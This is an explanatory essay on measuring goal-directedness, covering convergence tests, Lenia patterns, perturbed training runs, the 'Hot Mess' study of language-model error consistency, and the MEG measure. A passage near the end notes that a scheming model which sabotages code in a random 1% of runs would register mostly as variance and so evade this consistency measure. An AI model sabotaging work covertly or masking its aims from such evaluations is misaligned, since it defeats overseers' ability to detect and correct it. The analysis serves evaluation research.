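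Flint's program for the square root of two recovers if someone overwrites its estimate, because it keeps adjusting the estimate. But if someone changes the direct solver's output from 3 to 5, it stays at 5. If someone instead changes the 6 in the problem to 8, the output changes to 4, as it should. The direct solver's outputs don't converge in either case.

One remedy is to vary the problem and measure how far the score of the solver's answer is from the best possible score. That distance is zero for every problem, so the outcomes converge perfectly, but this time the tester needs to know the objective. When the problem is to minimize x² − bx, the solver always outputs half of b, and so does a program written to halve numbers. Nobody could tell from the outputs whether such a program was minimizing something or just dividing by two. Any correct calculator could likewise be described as minimizing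 the difference between its output and the right answer.

Even an iterative solver can converge on something other than what its user wants. The same commenter pointed out that a program may apply the quadratic formula by using iteration to find the square root and ordinary arithmetic for the rest. A tester who interfered with the square root calculation would correctly find that the program steers toward the square root, but the user wants the solutions of the equation. The commenter concluded that aligning the parts of an AI system that solve subproblems may not be the same as aligning the whole system.

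### Players who randomize

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they don't. A player who shows heads 60% of the time will lose 60% of the games to an opponent who notices. The best protection is to show each side half of the time with no pattern, so a sensible player might toss the coin to decide. The player is then amplifying small differences on purpose, because a slightly different flick of the thumb can reverse the next move, and two runs of the game soon diverge.

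Although the moves diverge, their frequencies converge on one half. This is weak evidence of an aim, because the average position under the doubling map also tends to one half. Giving the player a loaded coin that lands heads 60% of the time would reveal more. A player who simply tossed it would be predictable. A more careful player could use the mathematician John von Neumann's method of tossing the coin twice, showing heads after heads-tails and tails after tails-heads, and starting again after two of the same. Heads-tails and tails-heads each come up 24% of the time, so the player's moves would remain evenly balanced.

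The trick works for any fixed bias, and the player doesn't have to measure the bias. If the tester records frequency as the outcome, the player passes a convergence test in which the coins are loaded. A tester who recorded only individual moves would see noise in both cases.

### Choosing the outcome variable

Finding a variable that converges is very weak evidence that something aims at it, because almost every system has one. Under the doubling map, every run stays between 0 and 1. In a sealed room, the total energy stays the same whatever the occupants do. Marken's comparison with expected variation excludes both cases, because neither fact would have changed even without a response, so there is no variation for a response to reduce.

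Searching through many variables also risks finding false goals. If a tester tries 1,000 variables and each has a 1% chance of converging by accident, about ten will look like goals. If the tester tests those ten again with new disturbances and the accidents are independent, only 0.1 false goals will remain on average, while a variable the system controls should converge both times. The tester needs to include the goal among the candidates but doesn't need to know it in advance, so the choice of variable isn't always circular.

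This procedure could find the comet, the three roots and the player's even mix of heads and tails. It couldn't show that the thermostat's dial is a goal and the weather isn't, or that a program is minimizing a function and not halving a number, because the same behaviour fits both descriptions. It also requires the tester to think of measuring the right quantity. If someone wants to eat at a different restaurant every week, any small disturbance may change the order of their visits. A tester who records only the restaurant's name each week will then see no goal, although the number of different restaurants visited in ten weeks is ten in every run.

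## What have experiments on simulated patterns and neural networks found?

Simulations suit perturbation tests because an experimenter can copy a system exactly, change one thing in the copy and run both to the end. Researchers have done this with moving patterns on a grid and with neural networks during training. In both cases, the perturbed runs ended up alike in one respect and very different in another. Other researchers compared repeated answers from language models to see whether the models' mistakes are consistent enough to suggest a wrong goal.

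### Moving patterns in the Game of Life and Lenia

Randall Beer's 2014 study of the glider in the Game of Life was a forerunner of this work. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* reports that Beer classified all 2²⁴ perturbations (about 16.8 million, the number of ways to set 24 cells on or off) by how they changed the glider's form, handedness and direction of travel. An exhaustive test avoids the mistake Flint made with his square-root program, when he overestimated the basin by relying on a few convenient starting points.

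Each cell in Lenia can take any value between 0 and 1, so nobody can test every perturbation. At each step, a growth rule raises or lowers a cell's value depending on a weighted average of the cells around it. Under some rules, patterns form that keep their shape as they travel.

The 2026 study disturbed four of these patterns by hiding parts of the grid, which removes information rather than adding a solid obstacle. The rule leaves hidden cells out of nearby cells' averages instead of counting them as empty. If hidden cells carry a quarter of the weight in a cell's average, the rule scales up the other three quarters to compensate.

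In the first experiment, the researchers placed each pattern at the centre of ten environments with differently shaped hidden regions. In each environment, they started it in each of 360 directions and ran it for up to 2,000 steps. Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from hidden regions, although the rules were not designed to make them do so. The researchers call this "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown. The fourth pattern died when it met a hidden region. The best survivor, the Orbium, began to turn before any of its own body was hidden, because its cells' averages include cells some distance ahead.

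The researchers judged whether a pattern had recovered by listing the values of its active cells from highest to lowest and comparing this list with a reference list, the median of 5,400 snapshots of the undisturbed pattern. The distance between two lists is the average difference between their entries. For example, the lists 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 are about 0.07 apart. A pattern counted as recovered once its average distance from the reference over five consecutive frames was no more than the largest distance between the reference and any of the 5,400 snapshots. It counted as dead if almost nothing was left of it. In the remaining runs, the pattern grew without limit or turned into something else.

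The list does not record the pattern's position or heading, so the researchers measured changes of heading separately. It also does not record how the cells are arranged, so two quite different shapes could have the same list. The researchers accept this because the distance reliably separated the outcomes they cared about.

The second experiment placed a permanent hidden patch, three cells by three, at each active cell of each pattern in turn. Many of the disturbed patterns recovered their shape but moved off in a new direction, turning away from the side the patch was on. The patch positions that caused the sharpest turns were next to those that killed the pattern or permanently changed it. In one pattern, moving the patch slightly could change a gentle turn into a complete reversal.

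The pattern made large turns only when it recovered slowly and became badly distorted on the way, though many slow, distorted recoveries produced little turning. The researchers conclude that large turns occur near the edge of the basin of attraction, where slightly different states can lead to recovery, death or a different pattern. They inferred this from the recoveries and the neighbouring lethal patches, and didn't map the edge itself.

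Different disturbances lead back to the same shape but not to the same heading, a combination they call *partial equifinality*. A marble in a ring-shaped gutter is also partly equifinal, since it always settles at the lowest level but can stop anywhere around the ring. But a marble pushed straight up the side rolls back to the same place, whereas in Lenia a disturbance to the shape can also change the heading. Navigation depends on this link between shape and heading. Like the others, the pattern that died in the first experiment could in principle face any direction, but disturbances to its shape rarely turned it.

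The researchers suggest that the patterns' goal, if they have one, is to persist in their usual form. The recoveries are weak evidence for this, partly because the researchers chose patterns already known to be stable. The turns are more impressive, since nobody designed or evolved these patterns to cope with hidden cells. But the researchers trace the turning to the dynamics that maintain a pattern's shape, and they point out that the same mechanism could have turned a pattern toward the hidden region. The study also covers only four patterns and one kind of disturbance.

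### Training the same network twice

A neural network contains many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them step by step to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors. Because we already know this goal, training is a useful case for checking the convergence test.

Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then finished training both copies on the same data in the same order, so the perturbation was the only difference between them. Their main example was a 20-layer network trained for 25,000 steps to sort small photographs into ten categories.

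They compared the final networks mainly by the *barrier* between them. Along a straight line from one set of weights to the other, the barrier is how far the loss rises above what one would expect from the losses at the two ends. For example, the function in Flint's square-root program, (x² − 2)², is zero at both minima but 4 halfway between them, so the barrier is 4. A large barrier means two networks have settled in separate valleys.

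At the start of training, changing a single weight could send the copies into separate valleys. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied only 125 steps later. Halfway through training, only very large perturbations, about a tenth of the size of the network's initial weights, had any such effect.

Yet the perturbed networks finished with nearly the same loss. With the standard settings, the final loss averaged 0.13 and varied by about 0.01, and the networks classified 89% of new images correctly. A network that gave all ten categories equal probability would have a loss of about 2.3 and be right 10% of the time. Across eight training setups, the average loss ranged from 0.12 to 0.15. These averages are close partly because the researchers chose the length of training in each setup to reach a similar loss. But that doesn't explain the narrow spread within a single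 setup, where every run had the same length.

Training runs therefore diverge in their weights but reach a narrow range of losses. It is less clear whether two particular runs also converge in loss. Changing one weight probably alters the loss by far less than 0.01 at first, so the two runs may end slightly further apart in loss than they began. Like runs of the Lorenz system, they can separate from each other within a small set that nearly all runs reach. Agreement between the runs alone wouldn't show that training has a target, because untrained networks also agree, at about 10% accuracy. The evidence for a target is that both runs move from this very common level of performance to a much rarer one.

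Two networks can have different weights and still compute exactly the same thing, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, only reorders the weights. Altıntaş and colleagues tried to undo such swaps by matching up the neurons of the two copies, but the barriers didn't shrink. The copies' internal responses to the same images also differed. In the main experiments, combining the outputs of two copies helped more when their internal responses were less alike, which suggests that the copies were making different mistakes. This pattern didn't hold for another type of image network.

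The study's results don't fit the usual picture of chaos, despite its title. The distance between the copies didn't grow exponentially, and it grew at almost the same pace whatever the size of the initial change. In a linear system, an initial change ten times larger would have produced a distance ten times larger.

Weights can diverge more in networks that perform better. The researchers took a language model, BERT, at three stages of its general training and trained it further to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The version with the most general training had the largest barriers between perturbed copies, but it also had the highest final accuracy, at 91%, compared with 89% and 84% for the two earlier versions. Someone who looked only at the weights would therefore have seen the least evidence of a target in the most accurate runs.

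### Are language models' errors consistent?

A language model can give a different answer each time someone asks it the same question, because it chooses its words partly at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this variation to study whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal.

They split a model's average error into two parts:

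error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half is right on average, so its total error, also 4, is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

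The researchers tested three models from 2025 (Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the Qwen3 family, which includes models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions and software repairs, usually with at least 30 attempts each. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probabilities a model gives to each option. For software, they recorded which tests the repaired program passed. If a model's repairs fail the same test every time, the error is bias, and if they fail different tests, part of the error is variance.

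In every setting, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about as accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence. Some wrong answers may only look plausible after a long argument, in which case the longer attempts would scatter more because of the question rather than the model.

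The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. The same would happen in the model room if a random draught changed the temperature by about one degree at every step. After 100 steps, the typical deviation would be 10 degrees without the thermostat and about 2.3 degrees with it.

Deviations caused by a steady pull in one direction would build up even faster, because they would never cancel. If the draughts also cooled the room by half a degree per step on average, variance would make up 80% of the squared error after one step but only about 4% after 100. We might therefore expect a model with a constant pull toward a wrong goal to become *less* incoherent over longer tasks. The opposite trend is some evidence against such a pull, though real tasks are rarely just a sum of independent steps.

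Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as incoherent or somewhat more so. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up a greater share of the remaining error.

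Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini made its errors more consistent, because the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same. Averaging works for exam questions, but a model acting in the world often can't undo one attempt and try again.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a 2026 post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, argues that in most of the experiments, errors stayed equally consistent or became more consistent as models grew. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of the three main comparisons showed the opposite. But one of those two was a survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence, and the other used the small networks that imitate an optimizer. Neither is strong evidence about large language models, so RobertM's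 more cautious reading seems better. The finding about longer reasoning has much more support.

RobertM also objected that "incoherence" suggests much more than the study measured. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth would count as almost completely incoherent, even though it makes hardly any errors. In an earlier reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. Another post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that even this narrower quantity combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

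### Does a consistent error have a target?

Consistent errors matter for the convergence test because they are a form of convergence, in which many varied runs end in the same wrong place. But a broken model that gives the same output to every question also has perfectly consistent errors, as RobertM pointed out and Sohl-Dickstein accepted. Nothing steers such a model toward that output, so consistent errors alone don't show targeted optimization.

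Even when a system has a target, its consistent error may not reveal what the target is. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but its sensor reads two degrees too high, the room settles at 18. An observer would find the same steady two-degree gap from 20 if the sensor were accurate and someone had deliberately set the thermostat to 18.

Bias is defined only relative to a right answer, so Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with well-defined targets. When they asked models open-ended questions about safety, they could measure how much the answers varied but not how biased they were. Their method can show that a model consistently misses the target its designers chose, but not what other target the model might be pursuing.

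RobertM complained that the paper largely ignores *deceptive schemers*, models that hide a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein answered that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that its designers didn't want. But if a schemer acts rarely, its errors show up mostly as variance. Suppose a model sabotages a program in a random 1% of runs and otherwise works perfectly. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, its average score is 0.99. The squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099, so 99% of its error counts as incoherent, even if every act of sabotage serves the same goal.

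More informative tests change the situation so that the usual error no longer leads to the suspected goal. Suppose a model keeps choosing option B, a wrong answer, on a multiple-choice exam. If someone reorders the options and the model still chooses B, it probably prefers the letter. If it chooses the same wrong answer under a new letter, it probably has a false belief. To show that the model wants the exam-taker to fail, researchers would need to find that it changes its answers when different ones would cause the failure.

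### Predicting actions from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures how well one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is pursuing a particular goal. MEG doesn't depend on convergence. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour.

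In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse can tell which. It goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. To measure how goal-directed this is, they first give each outcome a utility, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

Next, one works out how mice of every level of skill would behave if they wanted cheese. For each level of average utility, MEG uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. With a single decision, this gives

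probability of an action = e^(β × its expected utility) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all actions.

β represents the mouse's skill. When β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. With β at about 0.69, the mouse should go toward the cheese 80% of the time, which is how often it does.

Finally, one compares this prediction with random guessing:

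MEG = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of actions).

For this mouse, the first term is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, and the second is ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so its score is about 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give it a negative score instead.

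MEG and the convergence test can disagree. A mouse that always goes left ends in the same place wherever the cheese is, so its position converges perfectly. Its MEG for cheese is zero, because assuming that it wants cheese doesn't help predict what it does. A mouse that always finds the cheese ends up on different sides, depending on where the cheese is, but its MEG for cheese is 0.69.

However, the score depends on which goal one tests. The mouse that always goes left also scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to unknown goals by searching a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. If the class is broad enough to include a reward for whatever the system does, any completely predictable behaviour gets the highest score. Flint raised the same difficulty about rankings that fit any system's behaviour.

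MEG doesn't exclude the ball in the bowl either. If we treat rolling left or right as its two possible actions and give lower positions higher utility, the ball always takes the better action and scores 0.69. The measure can also miss a goal. In matching pennies, a player who tries to win by choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability scores zero.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

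Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, measures such as MEG show only how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

Some of their examples concern goals that a system can't affect. If there is no cheese, a mouse searching for it and a mouse wandering at random do equally well. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is zero in such cases. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every way of behaving is equally goal-directed. This seems less paradoxical if we read the score as measuring evidence, because the mouse's movements then provide none either way. But MEG still can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese it can't get from one that doesn't want cheese.

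They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the score here depends on how one models the mouse's choices and what counts as affecting the outcome. The example shows an advantage of MEG over the convergence test. Every run ends in the black hole, so the outcome converges completely, but if all the mouse's choices have the same utility, its MEG is zero, which is correct because its choices aren't what brings it there.

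Their objection about how precisely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food. All three goals predict the same movements if that piece is the only food available, so they get the same score. A tester could swap the cheese for bread, but there would always be further goals that the new test didn't separate.

MEG also has difficulty when several agents respond to one another, because it treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed probabilities. If two mice compete for the cheese, one mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first mouse to do. Game theory can handle the competition, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

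Rajcic and Søgaard think a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues could help with some of the simpler cases. It measures what a system is able to do, then how fully the system uses those abilities for a given goal. Separating ability from use would also help with the language models, since a model that fails because a task is too hard may make the same errors as one that isn't using its abilities.

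Researchers who agree on the mouse's options, its possible goals and the effects of its actions will all calculate 0.19, but the calculation doesn't give them a reason to describe the mouse in that way. The claim that goal-directedness can't be objective is therefore too strong if it means that one score is as good as another.
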